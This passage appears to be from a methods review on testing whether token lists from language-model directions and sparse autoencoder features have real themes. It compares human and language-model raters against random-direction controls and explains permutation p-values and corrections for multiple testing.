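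*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) criticizes the test for requiring human effort every time and for giving only a yes-or-no verdict on each dimension. Asking several questions per list also addresses the second objection, since with ten questions a list can score from 0% to 100%. The effort is modest. Chang and colleagues paid each worker 7 to 15 cents for ten questions.

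### Lists that pass or fail for the wrong reason

A list can pass because of its spelling or grammar alone. For example, the first four tokens in the GPT-OSS-120B list of plurals suggested "eating out". If raters see *pizzas, buses, laptops, carpets* and *river*, they should easily pick out *river*, because it is the only singular. If *rivers* replaced it, they would have little basis for choosing it. The first version is a fair test of "plural nouns", but its result is not evidence for "eating out".

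Chang and colleagues told raters to consider meaning and ignore grammar and spelling. But raters who can't find a connection in meaning may use other clues, so choosing an intruder that matches the other words in form is safer than relying on the instructions. It also helps to ask raters afterward why they chose that word.

A list with two real themes can fail this test. Another list from the same model had nine English plurals and six other tokens, mostly German words or pieces of them. Drawing four of those 15 tokens at random gives three plurals and one other token 37% of the time. If that other token is *Müll* and the intruder is *walked*, neither fits with the plurals, and the rater has to guess which one is the intruder. The pattern-marking task handles this better because raters can record two themes.

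Hoyle and colleagues found that intrusion scores, ratings and automatic measures could all favor different topics. The usual automatic measure is *normalized pointwise mutual information* (NPMI), which is high when words occur near each other more often than chance would predict. For two words $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)},$$

where $P(a)$ is the share of short stretches of text that contain $a$, and $P(a,b)$ is the share that contain both. It is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that only ever appear together. If each word appears in 1% of stretches and both appear in 0.1%, it is 0.33.

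| Topic begins | NPMI | Average rating out of 3 | Raters who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| condolences, mourns, mourn, board_of_directors | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| city, mayor, state, new_york | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

Hoyle and colleagues picked these topics because NPMI and human judgment differed so much on them, so they aren't typical. Each disagreement has a plausible explanation. Raters may have found the intruder in the first topic because it was the only ordinary word among financial abbreviations. The second topic comes from death notices and the third from property listings. *board_of_directors* and *taxes* make sense in those contexts, but people could mistake either for the intruder. People rated the death-notice topic highly, but they found its intruder little more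 often than the 17% expected from guessing among six words.

The disagreement also affected comparisons between whole topic models. A neural model called D-VAE scored clearly higher on NPMI and did better on the intrusion test, though by less, while an older method got higher ratings. D-VAE's topics contained more specialized words, and its scores on both human tasks rose when the researchers excluded people who didn't know those words. In simulated comparisons, even the best automatic measures showed a difference that human judgments didn't support about a fifth of the time.

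NPMI is a poor fit for token lists. Fragments such as *iquette* aren't words, so a program can't count them in the usual way, and *pizzas* and *carpets* seldom appear together although both are plurals. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) scores lists by distance instead. It draws ten intruders for each axis and gives a higher score when they lie far from the top five words. If the distances come from the same embeddings that produced the list, a set of near-duplicates from a random direction will score very well.

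### Why random directions need the same test

Control lists should be tested too, because random directions sometimes give related tokens. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time, but that is the right baseline only if the tokens in a control list are unrelated. If people were asked which token does not belong in *determines, distinguishes, emphasizes, operates* and *purple*, nearly everyone would choose *purple*, although the four verbs come from a random vector in GPT-2-large.

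Suppose 20% of random directions give a list with a theme, and raters find the intruder 90% of the time for those lists and 20% of the time for the rest. The average score for random directions is then

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 34\%.$$

If the real lists score 45%, they are 25 points above guessing but only 11 points above the controls.

The word-embedding studies also suggest that arbitrary directions can beat guessing. Methods such as GloVe and word2vec fit the dot products between vectors, which stay the same if the whole space is rotated, so their coordinates are close to arbitrary directions. Those coordinates still scored between 23% and 31% in the three later studies. Faruqui and colleagues reported a much higher 57% for ordinary vectors, perhaps because they tested the coordinates that varied most. A new method that scored 50% would look impressive compared with the guessing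 rate but would still be below the 57% for ordinary vectors.

Control lists also help find flaws in the questions. If the intruder is usually the only common word among rare strings, raters will spot it too often in both real and random lists, and the high control score will make the problem visible. Intruders need to be matched equally carefully in both sets. Otherwise, an intruder taken from a real list may stand out in a control list just because the control list has more fragments, which would raise the baseline and make the real lists look worse than they are.

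## Using language models as raters

People read lists slowly, so researchers have also used language models as raters, since they can read thousands of lists quickly. But language models can also find themes that aren't there, so their ratings need control lists as much as people's do.

### Reading GPT-2's singular vectors by hand

In 2022, two researchers posted a study of GPT-2's weights on a research forum. They first found that the token lists for most individual neurons had no clear theme, so they suspected that earlier published examples were cherry-picked. They then tried singular vectors, working mainly with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They decomposed matrices from the feed-forward blocks, which have an input matrix and an output matrix, and from the attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one position in the text to another.

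One attention head in layer 22 had separate singular vectors for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head had a vector with tokens related to fire at one end and ice at the other. The researchers estimated that 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers were highly interpretable.

As a control, they applied the same method to matrices of Gaussian noise and reported no semantic structure at all. They don't say how many lists they checked or how they judged them. The result is surprising because the singular vectors of noise are isotropic random directions, and the informal estimate for GPT-2-large was that 20% of such directions give a themed list.

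A stricter standard could explain the difference. When the two researchers later labeled lists by hand, they required about 70–80% of the tokens to fit a theme. A pattern covering ten of 30 tokens would fail that test, and the list of verbs from GPT-2-large would be borderline, since only six to eight of its ten tokens fit. If the researchers held the noise lists to this standard, "no structure" may only mean that none of the lists they read had a theme covering that large a share of its tokens.

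For the hand labeling, the researchers read the token lists for the first 40 singular vectors of the feed-forward input matrix in every layer, 960 lists in total. This took about six hours, an average of 22 seconds per list, compared with 8.5 minutes for Geva and colleagues' annotators. The researchers rejected lists that mixed two clear themes and usually rejected vague ones. The share they accepted rose almost steadily from the early layers to the late ones. Within each layer, they usually rejected the first vector because its list was mostly very common tokens or punctuation. The share accepted was highest in the middle ranks and fell after that.

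A strict threshold and a habit of rejecting doubtful cases both guard against false themes. However, the readers had devised the method themselves and knew that every list came from GPT-2. They didn't mix in any controls, so it's unknown how many lists from random directions they would have accepted when spending 22 seconds on each.

### GPT-3 as labeler and verifier

The first 50 singular vectors of every attention head in GPT-2 medium make 19,200 lists. The researchers estimated that reading them all by hand would take about 100 hours, so they used OpenAI's GPT-3, then a leading language model. Their prompt presented the task as a verbal aptitude test, with several example lists and answers followed by the list to be labeled. GPT-3 had to name what most of the words had in common or reply that they had no shared meaning.

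GPT-3's answers depended heavily on the examples it was given. It made up themes for lists that clearly had none when most of the examples had a theme, and it rejected every list when most of them didn't. If one example was about fire, it tended to label other lists "fire" too. Adding a single example sometimes made the results much worse. Sampling several answers and choosing the best didn't help, because GPT-3 gave nearly the same answer every time, even when it was wrong.

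The researchers settled on a prompt with mostly negative examples to offset GPT-3's tendency to invent themes. They also added a *verifier*, a second prompt in which they gave GPT-3 the list and the proposed label and asked whether the label was correct. A direction counted as interpretable only if the labeler named a theme and the verifier accepted it. The verifier rejected some invented themes, but also some sensible ones.

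There was no set of correct answers to test the prompts on, so the researchers relied on spot checks. They sometimes preferred GPT-3's label to their own. Some of the examples in the prompts are also questionable:

| Example list | Answer the prompt gave as correct | What the list contains |
|---|---|---|
| Very common tokens, such as *the*, *and*, *of* and the comma | "prepositions" | Five prepositions among 15 tokens |
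| Includes *balloon, feather, flying, Wings, FAA* | No shared meaning | About ten of 15 tokens related to flight |
| Includes *total, complete, all, olute, unconditional* | No shared meaning | About seven of 15 tokens related to completeness |

The last two answers are consistent with a threshold of 70–80%, but they also teach GPT-3 to reply "no shared meaning" to lists in which most people would see a theme. The first answer teaches it to accept a label that fits a third of the tokens. Four of the example lists appear in both prompts, so the labeler and the verifier could easily have made the same mistakes.

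The researchers ran the two prompts on the first 30 singular vectors of the feed-forward matrices in every layer of GPT-2 small, medium and large. That makes about 4,300 lists if they used both matrices in each layer. Roughly 70–80% of the lists passed in each model. The share often rose from 40–50% in the early layers to 80–90% in the later ones, much as it had in the hand labeling.

GPT-3 accepted about the same share of lists at every rank from 1 to 30, while the people had mostly rejected the first vector and accepted fewer of the later ones. The researchers called this difference a major inconsistency. The "prepositions" example may explain the difference at rank 1, because it taught GPT-3 to accept the kind of list that the people had rejected. At later ranks, GPT-3 may have kept naming themes for lists that no longer had real ones. Some of the decline in the people's acceptances may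 also have come after rank 30, since they read as far as rank 40.

### What the 70–80% figure leaves out

The researchers report running GPT-3 only on lists from GPT-2's weights, not on the noise lists or any other controls. GPT-3's *false-positive rate*, the share of control lists in which it would have named a theme, is therefore unknown.

The early layers give a rough upper limit. If GPT-3 invented themes equally often in every layer, its false-positive rate can't have been much above the 40–50% of lists that passed in the weakest layers. Suppose the rate was 45% and GPT-3 never missed a real theme. If $t$ is the share of lists with a real theme, then

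$$0.75 = t + 0.45\,(1 - t), \qquad t = \frac{0.30}{0.55} \approx 55\%.$$

So even on this unfavorable assumption, more than half of the lists would have had a theme. The limit is rough because early layers contain more word fragments, and GPT-3 may have invented themes less often for fragments than for whole words.

A commenter on the study also pointed out that researchers in information retrieval had long applied the same decomposition to tables of word counts per document, and had found readable themes there too. Even a real theme may therefore be weak evidence of how the network processes the words.

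The study's best evidence for a particular theme came from a deletion experiment that used no rater. The researchers deleted the fire vector from its attention head and gave GPT-2 a prompt that called for the word *fire*. The probability of *fire* fell much more than when they deleted other vectors from the head, and it rose when they deleted the ice vector. This supports interpreting the fire vector as related to fire, though deleting one vector rarely changed the model's overall behavior.

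### Models on the intrusion test

*Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* gave the intrusion test to language models as well as to people. It covered both ends of 512 components, or 1,024 lists for each type of vector.

| Rater | Ordinary word2vec vectors | Independent components |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 51% |

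The models and the people ranked the two types of vector the same way, and GPT-4 showed the largest difference. But people saw the top four words on each list plus an intruder, while GPT-3.5 saw four words drawn at random from the top 20. The paper compares overall scores, so it doesn't show whether people and models succeeded on the same lists.

GPT-3.5 also tended to choose words in certain positions, whatever the words were. The researchers therefore asked each question five times, rotating the words so that the intruder appeared once in every position. They counted the list as correct if the model found the intruder at least three times.

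This rule changes the score expected by chance. The paper uses a baseline of 20%, which is right for a model that picks one of the five words arbitrarily and sticks with it in every order. A model that always chose the third position would find the intruder exactly once in five tries and score 0%. One that guessed afresh each time would get three or more right in only

$$\binom{5}{3} 0.2^3\, 0.8^2 + \binom{5}{4} 0.2^4\, 0.8 + 0.2^5 \approx 5.8\%$$

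of cases. The 28% for ordinary vectors may therefore be further above guessing than it looks, and chance coherence may account for part of the gap.

### Ratings that hardly vary

Asking a model for a coherence score is simpler than running an intrusion test, but the scores can be nearly useless. Hingmire and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to rate the 15 topics that their 36 readers had interpreted. They used a three-point and a five-point scale, with and without a description of the texts, and repeated each prompt five times.

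On the five-point scale without a description, 12 of the 15 topics averaged exactly 4, and the others averaged 3.8, 4.2 and 4.2. The topic about religious freedom and Cuba was one of the two that averaged 4.2, although the readers had agreed on it least. It also got the maximum of 3 on the three-point scale, while the topic about student loans, on which the readers had agreed most, got 2.2.

None of GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores correlated significantly with the readers' judgments. The correlations with readers' judgments of whether the words had a connected meaning were all negative, ranging from −0.13 to −0.61. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 15 topics. All of the topics came from fitted topic models, and GPT-3.5-Turbo might have done better at separating such topics from random words. Anyone using a model's ratings should still check first whether they vary at all.

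In *Bridging the Evaluation Gap*, Tan and D'Souza (2025) tested three small open models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families on questions with known answers. They added an unrelated word, such as "Shakespeare", to lists of ten topic words and asked the models which words didn't fit.

| Task | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an unrelated word, newsgroup topics | 77% | 81% | 90% |
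| Finding an unrelated word, agriculture topics | 82% | 85% | 93% |
| Finding a word with the same meaning, newsgroup topics | 37% | 81% | 84% |
| Finding a word with the same meaning, agriculture topics | 29% | 74% | 81% |

A model passed the first test if it named the inserted word, even if it also named others. This rule favored Qwen, which flagged about two words per topic in the ordinary lists, while Mistral usually flagged one or none. But two words picked at random from 11 would include the inserted word only 18% of the time, so all three models recognized most of the inserted words.

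The second task matters because token lists contain many near-duplicates, and a rater that doesn't notice repetition may mistake it for a theme. For the agriculture papers, all three language models gave their highest coherence ratings to the topic model BERTopic, but two of them also found more repeated ideas in its lists than in those of any other topic model. Tan and D'Souza suggest that repetition inflated its coherence. Mistral's results were little help in judging this because it was poor at finding repeated ideas. When asked to rate the repetitiveness of newsgroup topics from 1 to 3, it gave all four topic models an average of exactly 2.000.

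The three models' judgments were also sometimes inconsistent. Llama gave BERTopic the best coherence ratings but flagged more stray words in BERTopic's lists than in other topic models' lists. These tests measure whether a model can spot an inserted word or a synonym, which is easier than judging how well 30 tokens fit together. They also don't compare the models' ratings with people's.

Newer models also differ in the themes they name. *When Models Disagree* (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4, sort public comments on policy into themes. GPT-5.4 produced about 237 different themes on average, and the Mistral model about 137. With one of the prompts, all four models agreed on only 1.4% of the comments, although each could tell supporters from opponents with 93–96% accuracy. Some of the disagreement may have been over wording, because two models can use different names for the same idea.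 But if the number of themes depends this much on the model, one model's count means little unless the same model has also read control lists.

### High scores for random features

Researchers also widely use language models to evaluate the features, or learned directions, of sparse autoencoders. One language model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes an explanation of the feature. To test the explanation, a language model then reads new texts with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the feature is active on those tokens. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

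*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied this procedure to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with random weights, then used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score 100 features from each autoencoder. Features from the trained and random versions of the largest model got similar scores, but in the smallest model, features from the random versions scored noticeably lower.

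The raters could tell when an explanation failed to predict a feature. In another control, the researchers gave every token a fresh random vector each time it appeared, so no feature could respond consistently to any word. Explanations of these features scored close to chance.

Many features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens, so an explanation as simple as "the word *river*" could be correct. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they captured more abstract ideas. The raters' score measures how well an explanation predicts a feature, regardless of whether the model had to learn that feature. Similarly, the label "thanks" would be right for a token list made of *thank*, *Thank* and *thanks* even if the direction were random.

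*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. One baseline fixed the feature directions at random values. Another let them change during training but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A third fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active.

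The randomized baselines scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The scores come from a single run, so it is unclear whether the small difference is real. Parts of each baseline still learned from the model's activations, so the raters may have been describing real patterns here too. Korznikov and colleagues propose their baselines as a routine check, and the case for this is strong because a score of 0.87 is unremarkable next to 0.90, even though it is far above 0.5.

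Neither paper had models read nearest-token lists, so neither gives a false-positive rate for them.

### Patterns in random data

Nobody appears to have published a test of how often current models name themes in random token lists. The closest evidence comes from *The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues, 2025). The paper showed five models (GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3) the first five numbers of a series and asked for the rule behind it. Of the 724 series, 100 were random, such as 2, 33, 9, 25, 51.

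All five models explained every simple arithmetic series correctly. For the random series, they usually made up a rule, and they identified the numbers as random in only 12.8% of their answers on average. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt allowing the model to answer "random" if it found no significant regularity.

| Model | Answered "random" for random series, original prompt | With "random" allowed |
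|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 83% |
| o3 | 28% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |

The added sentence did not make the models miss real rules. They still got every arithmetic series right, and their average scores rose slightly on the two other kinds of regular series. This is good evidence for including a "no theme" option in prompts about token lists. But the option barely helped Gemini, so a control is still necessary.

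The study also offers some support for verifiers. The o3 model gave a rule for 72 of the 100 random series and later, as the judge, rejected 48 of those rules as incorrect. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 produced patterns it could itself recognize as wrong. But the judging prompt also included how each series had been generated, so the judge had information that the labeler lacked. A verifier for token lists would not be told which lists were random. Its task would also be harder, because a rule is easy to check against five numbers, but whether two tokens belong together, such as *prior* and *upstream*, is often debatable.

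*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of 100 people with nine models, including more recent ones up to GPT-5.2. In one task, 18 of 26 statements about one community and nine of 13 about another described good behavior, the same proportion. When asked to choose a teammate from one of the communities, most models chose the community with more statements more often than people did. Mai and colleagues interpret this as a false association between the larger group and good behavior.

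That interpretation is open to question, because a cautious chooser could prefer the group with more evidence behind it without believing that its members behave any better. Another task, which asked whether two events in an ambiguous story were connected, is closer to reading a token list. The paper reports that models were more inclined than people to give a causal explanation. Neither task involved word lists, so these results are a reason to test current models on control lists, but they can't be used to estimate how often the models would fail.

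### A protocol for model raters

Language models can follow the same procedure as human raters, with a few changes. The instructions written for people, including the "no theme" option, can serve as the core of the prompt. The model should get the same prompt for real and control lists. It copies out the tokens that fit the theme instead of marking them, so that a program can check that they are on the list.

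If the prompt includes example lists, only half should have a theme. Several people should first agree on the answer for each example, so that a list about flight isn't used as an example of "no theme". The examples should come from directions outside the study. Afterward, the researcher can count how often the model uses themes from the examples as labels. If one example is a list of animals and the model labels control lists "animals" unusually often, the prompt is probably influencing its answers.

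The model needs to label each list in a new conversation. GPT-3 copied themes from the examples in its prompt, and a model could likewise copy themes from lists it labeled earlier in the same conversation. Separate conversations also prevent the model from comparing the lists and working out which ones are controls.

Researchers should also shuffle the order of the tokens, because models can favor certain positions. They can show the model each list in five random orders and keep a theme only if it appears in at least three. The tokens that the model copied out for each label are a better guide than wording to whether two labels match. "Moving water" and "rivers" are effectively the same theme if they cover the same eight tokens.

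A model from a different family and developer should repeat the labeling or serve as the verifier. A model that verifies its own labels may accept its own mistakes. Models from different families can also share mistakes because they are trained on much of the same text, so researchers still have to measure their agreement on control lists.

Running the whole procedure, including the verifier, on the controls then gives the false-positive rate. Changes to the prompt should be tested on a separate set of lists. People who don't know which lists are controls should also read a sample of both kinds. Comparing their answers with the model's on each list, separately for real lists and controls, shows whether the model is too generous, too strict or using different criteria.

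### Themes in 75% of real lists and 60% of controls

Suppose a labeler names themes in 75 of 100 real lists and in 60 of 100 lists from isotropic random directions. The 75% rate alone looks similar to the result for GPT-2's singular vectors, but the 60% rate on the controls shows that the labeler would have named themes in most of the real lists even if their directions had meant nothing.

The difference of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13, so the true difference could be as small as 2 points or as large as 28. With 400 lists of each kind, the margin would be about 6. Reading more lists takes a model little time, so there is little reason to stop at 100.

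It would be a mistake to conclude that only 15% of the real lists have a theme beyond what chance supplies. Let $t$ be the share that do, and let $s$ be the share of those in which the labeler names a theme. If it treats the remaining lists like controls, then

$$0.75 = s\,t + 0.60\,(1 - t), \qquad t = \frac{0.15}{s - 0.60}.$$

| Share of genuine themes that the labeler catches | Share of real lists with a genuine theme |
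|---|---|
| 100% | 38% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 75% | 100% |

The same two percentages could therefore mean that just over a third of the real lists have a genuine theme, or that all of them do. To narrow this down, the researcher needs to test the labeler on lists with known themes, such as 20 river names mixed with ten random tokens, and measure how often it finds the theme.

In the first row of the table, about 38 of the 100 real lists have a genuine theme, and the labeler also names a theme for about 37 that don't. A label it gives to a real list is therefore about as likely to be false as genuine.

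A verifier can help if it rejects false themes more often than genuine ones. If it accepts 90% of the genuine themes and 40% of the false ones, about 49 real lists and 24 control lists pass, and the difference grows from 15 points to 25. If it accepts 90% of both, about 68 real lists and 54 control lists pass, and the difference shrinks slightly. The number of labels a verifier rejects is therefore a poor measure of its value, because it can reject labels without improving the test.

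The 60% may arise because the labeler invents themes or because random directions bring related tokens together, as they did with the verbs in GPT-2-large. Running the labeler on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, which are seldom related, helps separate these causes. If it names themes in 55% of these random lists, invention or very loose themes account for most of the problem, and a stricter prompt may fix it. If it names themes in only 10%, most of the themes in the control lists come from the arrangement of the vocabulary, and a stricter prompt will help less.

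## Deciding whether one list beats chance

After raters have scored a real list and its controls without knowing which is which, the researcher can rank all the lists by score. The real list's rank shows how surprising its score would be if the direction meant nothing.

### From a rank to a p-value

Suppose there are $m$ control lists, and $b$ of them score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

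$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+m}.$$

If 7 of 99 controls score at least as high as the real list, $p = 8/100 = 0.08$. Researchers usually require 0.05 or less, so this list narrowly fails.

If the real direction is no different in kind from the random ones, its list is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, so it has an 8% chance of landing in the top eight. The formula comes from this count. The chance that the theme is accidental can be higher or lower than 8%, because it also depends on how many of the directions under study are meaningful.

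Many people use $b/m$ instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why this is a mistake. When no control scores as high as the real list, $b/m$ is zero, but no finite number of controls can show that chance would never produce such a score. Using $b/m$ also accepts too many meaningless lists. With 20 controls, a researcher who requires $b/m \le 0.05$ accepts a list when $b$ is 0 or 1, which happens for $2/21$, or 9.5%, of meaningless lists. With $(b+1)/(m+1)$, only $b = 0$ passes, and the rate is 4.8%.

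A control that ties with the real list counts as if it had scored higher, as in the proofs in *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014). A coarse rating scale produces more ties and so larger p-values. If the real list gets the top rating of 3 and so do 12 of the 99 controls, $p = 0.13$, even though no control did better. Averaging several people's ratings, or counting the tokens that fit the theme, reduces the number of ties. The score, like the sampling rules, has to be chosen before anyone reads the lists.

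*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the same formula for interpretability claims in general. In one experiment, the researchers trained probes on the activations of each layer of BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

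### How many controls to rate

With $m$ controls, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(1+m)$, so a list that beats all of 19 controls gets exactly 0.05. The formula is valid for any number of controls, but with only a few, a good list can easily miss the cutoff by bad luck.

Suppose a list is clearer than 97% of all random lists. The table shows how often it would pass at the 0.05 level and how long one rater would need to read it and its controls. The reading times assume 8.5 minutes per list, the average for Geva and colleagues' annotators.

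| Controls | Smallest possible p | Controls that may tie or beat the real list | Chance that the list passes | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 0 | 56% | 3 hours |
| 39 | 0.025 | 1 | 67% | 6 hours |
| 99 | 0.01 | 4 | 82% | 14 hours |
| 999 | 0.001 | 49 | over 99.9% | 142 hours |

For most purposes, 99 controls are a sensible compromise. Using a language model makes it practical to read 999 lists, but the result then depends on whether the model judges themes well.

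With three polite and three rude prompts, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, including the real one, so label shuffling can't give a p-value below 0.05, however many shuffles the researcher draws. Larger groups of prompts remove this problem.

### Sharing controls among several directions

Testing one list takes fourteen hours, but a researcher can save time by using the same controls for several directions. Testing 20 directions against 99 shared controls means reading 119 lists, which takes about 17 hours. Using separate controls for each direction would take 283 hours.

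Several directions can share a set of controls if the controls suit all of them. Lists from isotropic random directions can be shared by any directions in the same model, provided the matrix, score, $k$ and raters are the same. Covariance-matched controls can be shared by directions from the same layer. Label-shuffled controls depend on the prompts, so shuffles of polite and rude sentences can't be used to test a direction about dates.

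Statisticians call this design "many-to-one comparisons to a control", a term that *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) traces to a 1955 paper. All the results depend on the same draw of controls, so if the 99 controls happen to include unusually few good lists, every real list will look better than it should.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that, with $m$ shared controls, the p-values of any two meaningless directions have a correlation of $1/(m+2)$, or about 0.01 for 99 controls. This hardly affects a single pair, but it can matter when many p-values are combined. Fisher's method, a common way to combine them, assumes that they are independent. If a researcher uses it to combine three times as many p-values as there are controls, the false-positive rate rises from the intended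 5% to about 20%.

An unlucky set of controls can also raise the false-positive rate for the whole study. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of this rate across sets of controls. With 99 controls and a cutoff of 0.05, the rate averages 5%, but for 95% of sets it lies between about 2% and 10%. If many conclusions depend on one set of controls, it is worth checking whether they hold with a second set.

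### Correcting for many directions

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis, activity in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains, the analysis made a great many comparisons without correcting for their number.

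Testing many token lists carries the same risk. If a researcher tests 20 meaningless directions at 0.05, one will pass on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 64% if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of tests. For 20 directions, the cutoff becomes 0.0025, and a list needs at least 399 controls to reach it.

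The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted directions that are meaningless. The researcher sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the p-value in place $k$ is at most $\alpha k/n$, and accepts the first $k$ directions. Here $\alpha$ is the chosen limit on the false discovery rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the rule and its proof for p-values that share controls.

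Suppose a researcher tests 20 directions against 99 controls and is willing to let 10% of the accepted directions be false positives. These are the six smallest p-values, and the other 14 are all above 0.10.

| Place $k$ | p-value | Limit, $0.10 \times k/20$ | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | No |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.020 | Yes |
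| 5 | 0.04 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.030 | No |

The largest $k$ whose p-value is within its limit is 4, so the researcher accepts the first four directions, including the two whose p-values exceeded their own limits. A direction with a p-value of 0.04 would have passed if tested alone, but it fails here.

The 10% is an average over many studies, each with fresh controls, so the figure for a particular study can be higher. The proof by Bates and colleagues also assumes that the meaningless directions are independent, and two directions computed from nearly the same prompts would not be. The correction works only if $n$ includes every test, counting both ends of a direction separately and including directions that were abandoned.

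Using $b/m$ does the most damage when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, which survives any correction for multiple testing. Suppose a language model rated the lists of all of the roughly 37,000 value vectors in the smallest GPT-2, each against 999 controls. If every vector were meaningless, about 37 would still beat all their controls. The correct formula would give them a p-value of 0.001. They would then count as significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10% only if at least 369 vectors did equally well, ten times as many as expected by chance.

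### Why more raters can't replace more controls

Suppose 100 people read one real list and one control list, and all of them find the real one clearer. This establishes that the real list is clearer, but it is hardly any evidence about the real direction, because one of any two random lists will usually be clearer than the other. With one control list, the rank formula gives $p = 1/2$.

An ordinary significance test that treated the 200 ratings as independent observations would give a tiny p-value. That p-value would be valid evidence that these two lists differ. But whether a list beats chance depends on how it compares with all the lists that random directions could have given, and the study would have sampled only one of them.

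Extra raters make each list's score more reliable. One careless reader can push a good list below several controls, but averaging over three readers reduces that risk. If there is time for 300 readings, 15 people could each read 20 lists, or three people could each read 100. Using three people is usually better, because the p-value can then be as low as 0.01, although the scores are rougher. Fifteen people would give very precise scores, but with only 20 lists the p-value can't be below 0.05.

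### A claim about a method and a claim about one list

Geva and colleagues used ten random vectors, which were enough to support a claim about value vectors in general, because all 120 real lists from GPT-2 contribute evidence, but too few to support a claim about one list. With ten controls, the smallest possible p-value is $1/11$, or about 0.09, so even a list made up entirely of drinks could not have passed the usual 0.05 threshold.

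Suppose raters find a theme in 75% of a method's lists and in 20% of the controls. If every meaningful direction gives a themed list, the calculation used for the language-model labeler gives the share $t$ of directions that are meaningful:

$$0.75 = t + 0.20\,(1-t), \qquad t = \frac{0.55}{0.80} \approx 69\%.$$

The other 31% of directions are meaningless, and a fifth of them give a themed list by chance. Those lists make up about 6% of all lists. Since 75% of lists have a theme, $0.0625/0.75$, or about 8%, of the themed lists are due to chance.

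A single themed list from this method would still fail the rank test. If raters only answer yes or no, and 20 of 99 controls get a yes, a themed list has a p-value of 0.21. Yet 92% of the themed lists come from meaningful directions. The two figures are compatible because the p-value uses only the controls, while the 92% also uses the fact that the method usually works. For a method that rarely works, the same list would deserve much less trust:

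| Real lists with a theme | Directions that are meaningful | Themed lists that are due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 69% | 8% |
| 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 30% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% |

These percentages apply to a themed list drawn at random from the method's output, so they don't apply to one from a layer where the method works badly. They also don't measure whether a rater named the right theme.

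As in the labeler example, the true share of meaningful directions is higher than 69% if some meaningful directions don't give themed lists. The share is lower if the method's meaningless directions give themed lists more often than isotropic random ones do. If they did so 40% of the time, only 58% of the directions would be meaningful, and chance would account for 22% of the themed lists. Because of sampling error, with 100 lists of each kind, the 69% could plausibly be anything from 56% to 78%.

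A researcher who has a p-value for each direction can estimate the share of meaningless ones without deciding which lists count as themed. The p-values of meaningless directions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half should be above 0.5, while meaningful directions seldom have values that high. An estimate due to the statistician John Storey, which Bates and colleagues also use, is

$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{1 + (\text{number of p-values above } \lambda)}{n\,(1-\lambda)}.$$

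If 20 of 120 directions have a p-value above $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is $21/60$, so about 35% of the directions are meaningless.

### Coherence scores that reuse the embeddings

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* scores each list automatically by the average cosine similarity between its tokens, which takes less time than collecting human ratings. This score is partly circular because the same embeddings determine which tokens are on the list.

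A little algebra shows how. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the embeddings of two tokens, also rescaled to length 1. If their cosines with $v$ are $c_a$ and $c_b$, each embedding splits into a part along $v$ and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it. The cosine between the tokens is then

$$u_a \cdot u_b = c_a c_b + r_a \cdot r_b.$$

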